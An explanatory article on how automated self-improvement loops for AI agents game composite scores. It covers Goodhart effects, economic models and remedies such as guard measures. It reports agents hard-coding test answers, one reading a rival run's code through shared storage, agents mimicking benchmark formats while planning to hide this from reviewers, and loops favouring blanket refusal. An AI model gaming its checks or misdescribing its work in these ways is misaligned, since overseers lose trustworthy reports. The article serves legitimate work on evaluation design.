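# How self-improving agents game their own composite scores, and how to prevent it

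## What an improvement loop is and how its score can mislead

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act: its instructions, memory, tools and the code that decides what runs when. A self-improving agent uses the results of its own work to change part of that software or the model's weights. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the "scaffold" of software around it. They count a change as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task at hand, so an agent that rewrites its own standing instructions may qualify, but one that merely remembers the start of a conversation until it ends does not.

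An improvement loop automates this. It repeatedly proposes a change to the agent, scores the result, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change, so that nobody has to read hundreds of edits. But a change can raise the score without improving the quality people wanted. This is called gaming, whether or not any component of the loop intends it.

### The basic loop

The best-known minimal example of an improvement loop is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small but real setup for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The setup has three main files. The first holds the data preparation and evaluation code, which the agent may not change. The second holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-language instructions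 that a person writes.

In each turn of the loop, the agent edits the training file, for example by raising the learning rate. The script then trains a model for exactly five minutes, and the evaluation code computes validation bits per byte. This is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. If the number fell, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the earlier version. The loop repeats about twelve times an hour, or about a hundred times a night.

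The fixed clock stops the agent from lowering its score just by training for longer. Bits per byte, unlike loss per token, does not shift when the vocabulary size changes. Keeping all edits in one file means a person can still review them. As Karpathy acknowledges, the fixed clock also means that results from different machines are not comparable, since a faster machine does more training in five minutes.

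*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The result on the larger model is more convincing because the loop had not selected the changes on that model. Karpathy went on to claim that an agent swarm can do this for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". That is a much bigger claim, because bits per byte is an unusually well-behaved metric and most things people want from an agent have no metric like it.

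Kahn points out that autoresearch is not strictly self-improvement, because the agent tunes a different and much smaller model. It would become self-improvement if the agent edited its own prompt instead of the training file, and the rest of the design could stay the same.

### Who controls the scorer

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define self-improvement as a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and an evaluator determines what counts as better. They trace the field's failure modes to this dependence on an evaluator, so it makes sense to sort improvement loops by who controls the evaluator.

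In autoresearch, people set the scoring method in advance, as they do with labelled benchmarks and test suites with known answers. Other loops have no labels and use a judge, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of ReasoningBank, a memory system in which a model judges each of the agent's attempts in place of a test or a label. The same paper presents SelfSuite, in which the model writes the evaluation suite itself.

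Chen and colleagues rank these signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement weakens in the same order. Their observation comes from reading a very young literature (three quarters of the papers date from 2026), not from a controlled comparison. It fits what one would expect, because a loop can learn to exploit a judge's errors, and an agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones. Fixing the scorer in advance prevents both problems but not all gaming, since every real incident described below comes from a loop whose scorer the agent could not edit.

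### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer refund requests, and a loop rewrites the agent's prompt. Each test case is a customer's message, and each earns a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.5 × correct resolution + 0.3 × clarity + 0.2 × speed

Each of the three parts also runs from 0 to 100. People have labelled the correct resolution of every case, a judge rates clarity, and a timer measures speed. There is also a cap, which limits the score when the agent breaks a mandatory rule. If the agent breaches company policy, for instance by promising a refund long after the return window has closed, the case can score at most 50. A correct reply with 80 for clarity and 90 for speed scores 50 + 24 + 18 = 92. The same reply with a policy breach scores 50. The loop averages the scores over all cases and compares the averages.

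Nobody checks whether the advice still holds weeks later, so the score stays the same even if the customer has to write again because the agent quoted the wrong deadline.

This average is a composite score. It combines several measures into one number, which determines what the loop keeps. Each aspect of quality is a dimension. The score includes correctness, clarity and speed but omits the durability of the advice. True quality is what the shop wants from the agent, including whatever the score omits. The prompt now in use is the incumbent, and the rewrite that might replace it is the candidate. One run of the loop is a session, and the agent, its notes and its score history carry over between sessions.

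Any dimension missing from the score is an obvious weak point, because an optimiser has reason to shift effort from unevaluated dimensions to evaluated ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models this shift formally. A score can also mislead about the dimensions it includes.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a reliable pattern in the data tends to break down once people use it to control the outcome. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives the blunter, popular version: "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens, which matters because different causes call for different remedies.

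*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal (G) and the metric used as its proxy (M). It describes four mechanisms that cause this collapse. For the refund agent, G is true quality and M is the composite score.

The simplest model of the **regressional** effect is M = G + noise. The candidate with the highest M is probably good and probably also lucky, so its true quality is predictably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. Hu and Tang measured it in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the best-scoring rewrite if it beat the current instructions. When the loop selected on 16 test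 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 items never used for selection. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A cruder form of this effect comes from changing the random seed until the score improves, which *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists among the known tricks of single-score loops.

In the **extremal** pattern, the metric tracks the goal well over the range where people checked it, but optimisation pushes the system out of that range. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Amazon that sorted books into nested groups for recommendations. Its composite score measured how similar the books in a group were, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the top three levels. Among ordinary groupings, more similarity is better. The agent raised the score by making the codebook, the stock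 of codes for labelling groups, as large as possible. The groups became ever finer, until the deep levels held single books and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues call this "metric fixation", but it fits the extremal pattern closely. The refund agent's speed measure could fail in the same way. Cutting reply time from five minutes to one helps the customer, but cutting it from ten seconds to one probably means that the agent no longer looks up the order.

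**Causal.** An intervention can break the link that makes a metric track a goal. Suppose that in the refund agent's old transcripts, the agent tended to number its steps when it had understood the case, because a muddled reading rarely came out as a tidy sequence. The numbered steps in turn earned high marks for clarity. If a candidate prompt then requires numbered steps in every reply, the clarity marks rise, but the agent understands cases no better than before, and numbered steps are no longer evidence of understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, since the change acts directly on a variable between the goal and the metric. Picking out the numbered replies would have been a reasonable way to find good ones in the old transcripts, because the agent had not been forced to number them.

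In the **adversarial** variant, the collapse comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. The researchers asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write software that detects which Quran verses a speaker has recited from a noisy transcript. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better, and a blank program scored 2.0. Over three runs each, Claude averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007.

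Most of Codex's lead came from hard-coded answers. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse identifiers typed directly into the code, and one program had a lookup that mapped a single garbled transcript to its answer. Claude's programs contained no such identifiers. The count is mechanical and may include a few legitimate constants. The evaluation made hard-coding easy because its failure reports printed the expected verses and it scored the agents on the same recordings they were working on. A refund prompt that listed the right decision for particular test orders would game its score in the same way.

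After thirteen experiments, around where the Claude runs stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, and both agents had arrived at the same general algorithm. The tenfold gap came from later experiments, in which Codex turned its remaining failures into special cases. One task and six runs are too few to conclude that gaming usually arrives late, but the pattern is plausible, because an agent that has run out of real improvements can only raise its score further by adding special cases.

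### Selection is enough

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law need only selection pressure, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out. No part of the loop has to aim for a higher score, or even represent one, although the word "gaming" and the Codex case suggest deliberate cheating.

Hu and Tang consider a case in which every candidate is worse than the incumbent by an amount e, and the measurement error in each comparison has a standard deviation of e. About 16% of these harmful candidates will still measure as improvements, and the loop will keep them. The error in the kept candidates averages about 1.53e in their favour, so the log records an average gain of roughly 0.53e for each one when the true change was a loss of e. If e is 2 points on the refund agent's score, about one in six bad rewrites is accepted, and each lowers quality by 2 points but is logged as a gain of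 about 1 point on average. The log would show steady progress even if the proposer only shuffled sentences at random.

The assumption that every candidate is harmful is more realistic than it seems. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent.

The calculation assumes fresh test cases in every round, but most loops reuse the same ones. Reuse probably helps in one respect, because an incumbent that got in by luck keeps its lucky score, which the next candidate then has to beat. Hu and Tang saw a real decline in quality in exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered runs. It is safer to conclude that selection reliably inflates the score and only sometimes damages the agent.

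Even when a capable agent exploits a score, its intent is hard to establish and may not matter much. The instructions that Askarbekuly and colleagues wrote did not forbid typing in the answers. Codex did so, which the score rewarded, while Claude declined to write special cases although it was equally free to. In a follow-up study, one Codex run read a rival's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and Claude runs twice saved unrequested notes for "future runs" of the same task. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that none of this required adversarial intent, only an agent with a shell, a metric and a reachable source of information. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) similarly concludes that, in loops with model judges, enough optimisation tends to satisfy a signal instead of the real objective if the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy.

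This limits what a line such as "do not game the metric" in the proposer's instructions can achieve. It might have stopped Codex from typing in verse identifiers, but it can't prevent a lucky draw of 16 test items, and it would not help an agent that can't tell that its metric has stopped tracking the goal. Askarbekuly and colleagues changed the setup instead. They held back test recordings, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, isolated the runs from one another and told both agents about the held-out set. The typed-in identifiers disappeared, but because they made all four changes at once, nobody can say which of them were responsible.

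## Choosing what the score measures

Economists commonly argue that a quality the score leaves out, such as whether the refund agent's advice holds up over time, will probably suffer because work on it competes with work that earns points. The argument also applies to improvement loops, with a few changes.

### Why effort leaves what the score omits

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. A bonus only makes people work harder in a model with a single task, but when there are several tasks it also draws their attention away from the ones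 that earn nothing.

The effect can be so strong that it is best to offer no bonus at all. Suppose a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time and to take care over details, but only punctuality is easy to measure, and the job is worthless without any care. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all of the contractor's attention to it, so the homeowner does better with a flat fee.

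This result assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Language models arguably fit this assumption quite well, since they make a reasonable attempt at most tasks without being scored. A loop that optimises a partial score can therefore leave people worse off than no loop at all.

The effect reverses when work on one task makes another easier. A refund agent that looks up the order before replying will decide more cases correctly and quote the right deadline more often, so rewarding correctness alone could also improve durability. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus becomes more attractive in such cases. Whether two dimensions compete or help each other has to be tested for each pair, and the more pessimistic models below mostly assume that they compete.

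*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that pursues an incomplete objective indefinitely. People value many attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited and the machine's objective covers only some of these attributes. If the optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on a measured attribute, so the optimisation would not have settled.

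That may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

In one illustration of the model, the designers of a recommender system value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, the total cannot exceed 14.1. As the system optimises this objective, total value first rises, then levels off and falls. A self-improvement loop can behave the same way, so a few early rounds that users actually like are weak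 evidence that the score is safe to optimise for longer.

### A model of the shift

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang adapt the economists' model to AI agents. They start from four axioms. Quality has several dimensions; the evaluation covers only some of them; the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation; and the agent has a limited budget of effort, such as computation. (A fifth axiom, about tools, comes in later.)

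Each dimension has a true weight w, which expresses how much people value it. Each measured dimension also has a weight r in the score. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a sum of qualities with these effective weights:

measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, the agent pursues what people want, whatever the score rewards. When λ is near 1, it pursues only the score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The agent only has to behave as if it were maximising something, so the model also fits loops driven by selection alone.

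Their Proposition 1 compares the agent's division of effort with the ideal division of the same budget. Under the agent's division, no unmeasured dimension gets more effort than it ideally should, and true quality is lower than under the ideal division. This happens because the budget is fixed and effort moves towards dimensions with a higher ratio of effective weight to true weight. That ratio is 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and always higher for a measured one, because the score adds to its effective weight.

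In a simple example, people value three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1. The score measures only two of them, also with a weight of 1 each. Quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 3 units of effort to spend. Ideally, it spends 1 unit on each dimension, which gives a measured score of 2 and a true quality of 3.

If the alignment gap is 0.8, the measured dimensions keep an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the unmeasured one drops to 0.2. With square-root returns to effort, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights, which are 1, 1 and 0.04. Effort therefore moves from (1, 1, 1) to about (1.47, 1.47, 0.06). The measured score rises 21% to 2.43, which the loop logs as a gain, while true quality falls 11% to 2.67, so users get a worse agent.

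The size of the loss depends heavily on the alignment gap:

| Alignment gap λ | Effort on the unmeasured dimension | Measured score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 2.13 | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 2.43 | 2.67 |

A score can also include a dimension but give it the wrong weight. To cover both problems, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, D, as the effective weight divided by the true weight. It equals 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and λ(r/w) + (1 − λ) for a measured one. Suppose the score in the example gives the first dimension a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.5. The three indices are then 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and effort becomes (2.67, 0.30, 0.03). The second dimension loses 70% of its effort even though the score includes it, and true quality falls to 2.36. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy, the habit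 of telling users what they want to hear, to this kind of wrong weighting. If human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, their ratings give satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy.

The index is useful for ranking dimensions, and with a fixed budget only the comparison between dimensions matters. Wang and Huang also claim that an index below 1 means too little effort on a measured dimension and an index above 1 means too much, but this is not true in general. Lowering both score weights in the original example to 0.9 gives the measured dimensions an index of 0.92, yet each still receives about 1.47 units of effort instead of the ideal 1.

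### How far to trust the model

Proposition 1 compares an agent with the best that the same agent could do, but a person running a loop usually wants to know how the new agent compares with the old one. A loop that finds a faster way to search the order history has in effect enlarged the agent's budget. In the example with a gap of 0.8, a budget 26% larger brings total true quality back to 3, though the neglected dimension needs a budget 17 times as large to recover fully. But if the old agent was already neglecting that dimension to the same degree, any gain in productivity improves it a little. So the model predicts a shortfall from the agent's best, but a decline from the old agent only when the reallocation outweighs the gain in productivity.

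The strict version of the proposition, in which unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they should rather than at most the right amount, needs extra assumptions about how effort produces quality. Every dimension must receive some effort under both divisions of effort. Wang and Huang guarantee this by assuming that the first bit of effort on any dimension is extremely productive, as it is when quality is the square root of effort. Their supporting lemma also assumes that effort produces quality in the same way on every dimension, although the argument doesn't seem to need that.

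A more consequential assumption is that effort spent on one dimension improves only that dimension. Wang and Huang accept that work on one dimension can also improve a related, unmeasured one, and say that this weakens the distortion without removing it. The benefit might be large for the refund agent that looks up orders.

Nobody can determine the alignment gap from an agent's code or weights. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they don't report an estimate for any real agent. The comparison is also hard to make if the agent can tell when it is being tested. In the table, a gap of 0.2 causes almost no loss of quality and a gap of 0.8 causes a good deal, so without knowing the gap, one can't use the model to predict how much quality a particular loop will lose. But the order of the distortion indices depends only on r/w,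 so one can still find the most exposed dimensions.

### Does coverage shrink as agents gain tools?

Wang and Huang argue that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate. Each tool adds at least one dimension to evaluate, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of interacting tools adds another, such as whether the agent correctly passes the output of a database search into an email. With T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact.

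If every pair of tools interacts, 5 tools give 15 dimensions, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. With two measures per tool, coverage falls from 67% to 19% to 4%. It approaches zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider the normal case.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes α stays constant as tools accumulate. In a set of 100 tools, most pairs are probably never used in the same task. If each tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage can hold steady. The count also treats every dimension as equally important.

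A single end-to-end test can exercise many pairs of tools at once, and it covers every dimension whose decline would lower its score. Wang and Huang disagree, arguing that such a test covers only one dimension because it returns one number. This is hard to reconcile with their own model, in which the agent always responds to a single weighted sum, and a sum that included every dimension at its true weight would cause no distortion.

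They also conclude that gaming becomes more severe as coverage falls, citing Proposition 1, but that proves only that some loss exists. The loss need not grow. With 100 equally valued dimensions, square-root quality and a gap of 0.8, measuring 17 dimensions at their true weights loses about 25% of the attainable quality, while measuring just one loses about 7%, because the agent will put only so much effort into a single dimension. The loss does grow if the score divides a fixed total weight among fewer and fewer dimensions, as a score out of 100 would.

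Wang and Huang propose a direct test, giving the same model more tools and tracking its quality on dimensions outside the evaluation, but they did not run it. For now, their argument is a good reason to review the list of dimensions whenever an agent gets a new tool.

### Evidence from automated alignment researchers

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026), which kept the measures that agents optimised separate from those that researchers used as checks. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each of their methods trained a model for about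 30 minutes on one GPU.

The study gave its benchmarks three roles. Three to five hill-climbing benchmarks per fault produced the score that the agents tried to raise. A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw or knew about, tested whether the fix generalised. Three capability benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval), and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged one of them, regardless of its score. They also ran Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, but did not use its results to select anything in these runs.

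For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, so a score that combines several measures can produce real improvement. But when the researchers reduced the score to one benchmark, the improvement mostly stopped carrying over to others. On a single prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys instructions planted in its data, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two related benchmarks outside the score, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

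A repeat of this experiment for jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

The jailbreak runs also show agents neglecting something the score leaves out, in this case answering harmless requests. A benchmark of harmful requests rewards refusal, and the easiest way to score higher is to refuse more requests of every kind. The researchers therefore rejected any method whose model answered too few harmless prompts. Without that check, the loop would have selected models that were useless for ordinary questions. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the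 trained model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, against a required minimum of 58%.

The capability check worked less well. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the untrained one. With 200 test prompts, that requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though their IFEval scores all fell, five by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

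Each of those drops could be noise, but all ten together almost certainly are not. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. This assumes the ten results are independent, which is only roughly true because some faults shared a model and all shared the same prompts. A test on the pooled results would have detected the decline that the ten separate tests missed.

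The agents knew that they had to keep the capability scores from falling, which gave them some incentive to game that check. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of them, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and one such agent planned to describe its data as generic so that a reviewer would not notice its resemblance to IFEval. None of these attempts reached the top three. Still, they suggest that agents will optimise for a measure if it is used to reject candidates.

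The researchers did not use Petri to choose the winning methods, so they could use it to check independently whether higher-ranked methods were safer. For two faults, they audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods achieved nearly all of the safety gain, and the winners added little that the audit could detect. Because they audited only four methods per fault, the researchers treat it as an open question whether ranking above the middle brings any further safety gain.

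### A rare symptom and an accuracy of 95%

A measure can also seem to include a dimension but fail to capture it. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Massachusetts General Hospital that rewrites a prompt for finding symptoms in clinical notes. The researchers used 200 clinician-labelled notes for the loop and another 200 for validation. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12% and brain fog from Long COVID in 3%.

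The loop started from a prompt that contained only the symptom's name and ran for seven iterations. In each iteration, a Llama model classified the notes, and the loop computed the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it cleared). Other agents then critiqued the errors and revised the prompt to raise whichever figure was lagging.

For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1 and 0. At the third and sixth iterations the prompt found no cases, while accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Because 3% of the notes were positive, a prompt that always answers "no" would be 97% accurate.

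Accuracy is itself a composite score. At this prevalence it equals 0.03 × sensitivity + 0.97 × specificity. If doctors value the two equally, the distortion index of sensitivity at an alignment gap of 0.8 is about 0.25, barely above the 0.2 of a dimension that the score omits. Any average over both common and rare cases has the same problem. For example, if reports of dangerous products are rare, a refund agent could mishandle all of them and lose only a point or two.

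In the paper's design, the loop steered by sensitivity and specificity and compared prompts by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. The research group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), suggests instead that the loop collapsed because it was optimizing for accuracy. Accuracy was not its target, though it would have misled anyone who monitored the loop by it.

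The small number of positive cases is a more likely cause. At 3% prevalence, 200 notes contain about six positives, so one positive note changes sensitivity by about 17 points. The loop measured the right dimension, but on too few cases for the result to be reliable. When Cagan and colleagues added an agent to redirect the loop after setbacks, F1 for brain fog reached 0.47 on the notes used for the loop but was 0.00 on the validation notes.

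Cagan and colleagues had more success with an agent that let all seven iterations finish and kept the prompt with the best F1. It chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so the other six contributed nothing. They also report that the decline was worse for rarer symptoms, but their figures only partly support this. From first to last iteration, F1 fell by 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath, which was the most common of the three. Data on three symptoms from one hospital are too limited to show how the decline depends on rarity.

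### Listing dimensions and adding guard measures

The first step is to list everything that people want from the agent, before anyone asks what is easy to measure. Complaints are a good source, and so are replies that earned full marks but would still annoy an experienced member of staff. Rare but important groups of cases deserve their own lines. The list will never be complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives for AI with business contracts, which leave things out because a complete contract is too costly or impossible to write. The parties often expect to renegotiate once they know more. The list of dimensions also needs revising as people learn more, at least between sessions.

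The next step is to mark which dimensions the score measures. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by perturbation, which means changing one thing and seeing how the score changes. For the refund agent, one could take fifty good replies, put a wrong deadline in each and score them again. If the score stays the same, it doesn't measure durability, even if the scoring criteria list it.

Then compare the weights. Suppose the shop's staff divide 100 points among the four dimensions by how much each matters to them:

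| Dimension | Value to the shop (w) | Weight in the score (r) | r/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct resolution | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Durable advice | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Speed | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The loop will tend to favour clarity and speed and to neglect durability. Lowering the weights of clarity and speed is easy. Durability is harder to score because it takes weeks to find out whether the advice held up, which is too long for a loop that tries a dozen candidates an hour.

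For such dimensions the shop can add a guard measure, which people watch but the loop does not optimise. It has no weight in the score, and the proposer never sees it. For example, a member of staff could check the deadlines and amounts in 200 replies against company policy at the end of each session. A second guard could track how often the agent opens the order record before it answers, since skipping that step is the obvious way to gain speed. A third could separately measure how the agent handles reports of dangerous products, with enough cases collected or written that one mistake does not swing the result.

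People should decide before the run how large a drop would worry them, and check that the guard can detect it. If 90% of 200 replies pass, the uncertainty is about four points either way, so a two-point drop would go unnoticed. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many replies. Plotting each guard across sessions and looking at all the guards together also helps, because several small drops can be evidence of a real decline even when each is too small to be evidence alone.

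When a guard metric falls, somebody has to read the replies and find out why. The remedy may be to add the dimension to the score, or to protect it with a rule that rejects offending candidates, as the next section describes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some theoretical support for both. In their model, if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on the objective is a real gain. If people regularly rewrite the objective around the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value, each small step is an improvement, provided that the machine wastes nothing. They admit that it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant, and a guard can only cover dimensions that somebody thought to list. Once a guard is added to the score or used to reject candidates, the loop will start to optimise it too, and the shop needs a new guard to replace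 it.

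## Combining the measures and penalising violations

Once the shop has chosen its measures, it needs a rule that turns them into a decision about each candidate. The refund agent's weighted average and its cap of 50 both penalise bad behaviour, but some of the penalties are too low.

### What an average trades away

With weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.2 for speed, a gain of 2.5 points in speed makes up for a loss of one point in correctness. The people who set the weights were probably thinking about how important each measure was in general, not about this trade-off, but the loop still applies it when it compares scores.

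Even with the cap, a gain in speed can offset a breach. If a reply would otherwise score 92, a breach lowers its score by 42 points. One breach in 100 such cases therefore lowers the average by 0.42 points, and a gain of about 2.1 points in the speed score on every case makes up for it. A candidate with a slightly larger gain can promise one customer in a hundred a forbidden refund and still replace the incumbent.

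Trading one measure against another can go wrong even when every measure is sound. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, wrong answers in the required format, which earn two points out of three, whereas a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns one.

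This training cut a Qwen model's average accuracy on test problems from 55.9% to 37.5% but raised a DeepSeek model's from 8.5% to 15.9%, so an equal-weight sum is not always harmful. Yuan and colleagues propose weights that change during training, rising for any measure that lags, fluctuates or stops improving. The Qwen model reached 60.7% accuracy with these weights, but its average over the three measures was 66.8, against 75.4 with fixed weights. A loop that selected by the plain average would therefore have kept the fixed-weight model, which got far more problems wrong. Changing weights are also awkward in an improvement loop, because a new candidate's score is not comparable with that of an incumbent scored under earlier weights.

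A long checklist gives an agent more ways to make up for failing one criterion by scoring points on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained to answer medical questions using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. The model's score on such criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

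The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The shop could run the same test on its own score in an afternoon.

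When the researchers grouped the same criteria, word for word, so that a group earned credit only if all its criteria held, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, so the benefit may come more from no longer rewarding each item separately than from the all-or-nothing rule. Their full method also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. This method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The method still adds the groups' points together, so a good result in one group can make up for a failure in another.

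### Geometric means, minimums and protected dimensions

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the measures instead of adding them. For the refund agent, the score would be correctness^0.5 × clarity^0.3 × speed^0.2. The weights now set the trade-off between percentage changes, so a 1% fall in correctness needs a rise of about 2.5% in speed to offset it. Each lost point lowers the score more when the measure is already low, and a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. A stricter option is the minimum, which scores the agent by its lowest measure alone.

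Suppose the loop compares the incumbent with two candidates, one hasty and one curt:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Speed | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 | 80 | 60 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 60 |
| Hasty candidate | 72 | 80 | 95 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 72 |
| Curt candidate | 95 | 35 | 95 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 35 |

The average accepts the curt candidate, whose replies customers can hardly follow, and the other two methods reject it. But all three accept the hasty candidate, which gets eight more cases in a hundred wrong. The minimum favours it strongly because speed was the incumbent's lowest measure. For the same reason, raising the incumbent's correctness from 80 to 100 would not change its minimum. Taking the minimum also treats 60 for speed as worse than 72 for correctness, although the two scales are unrelated.

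To reject the hasty candidate, the shop has to treat correctness separately. It can make correctness a protected dimension, so no candidate may replace the incumbent if it scores lower on correctness, however much it improves on other measures.

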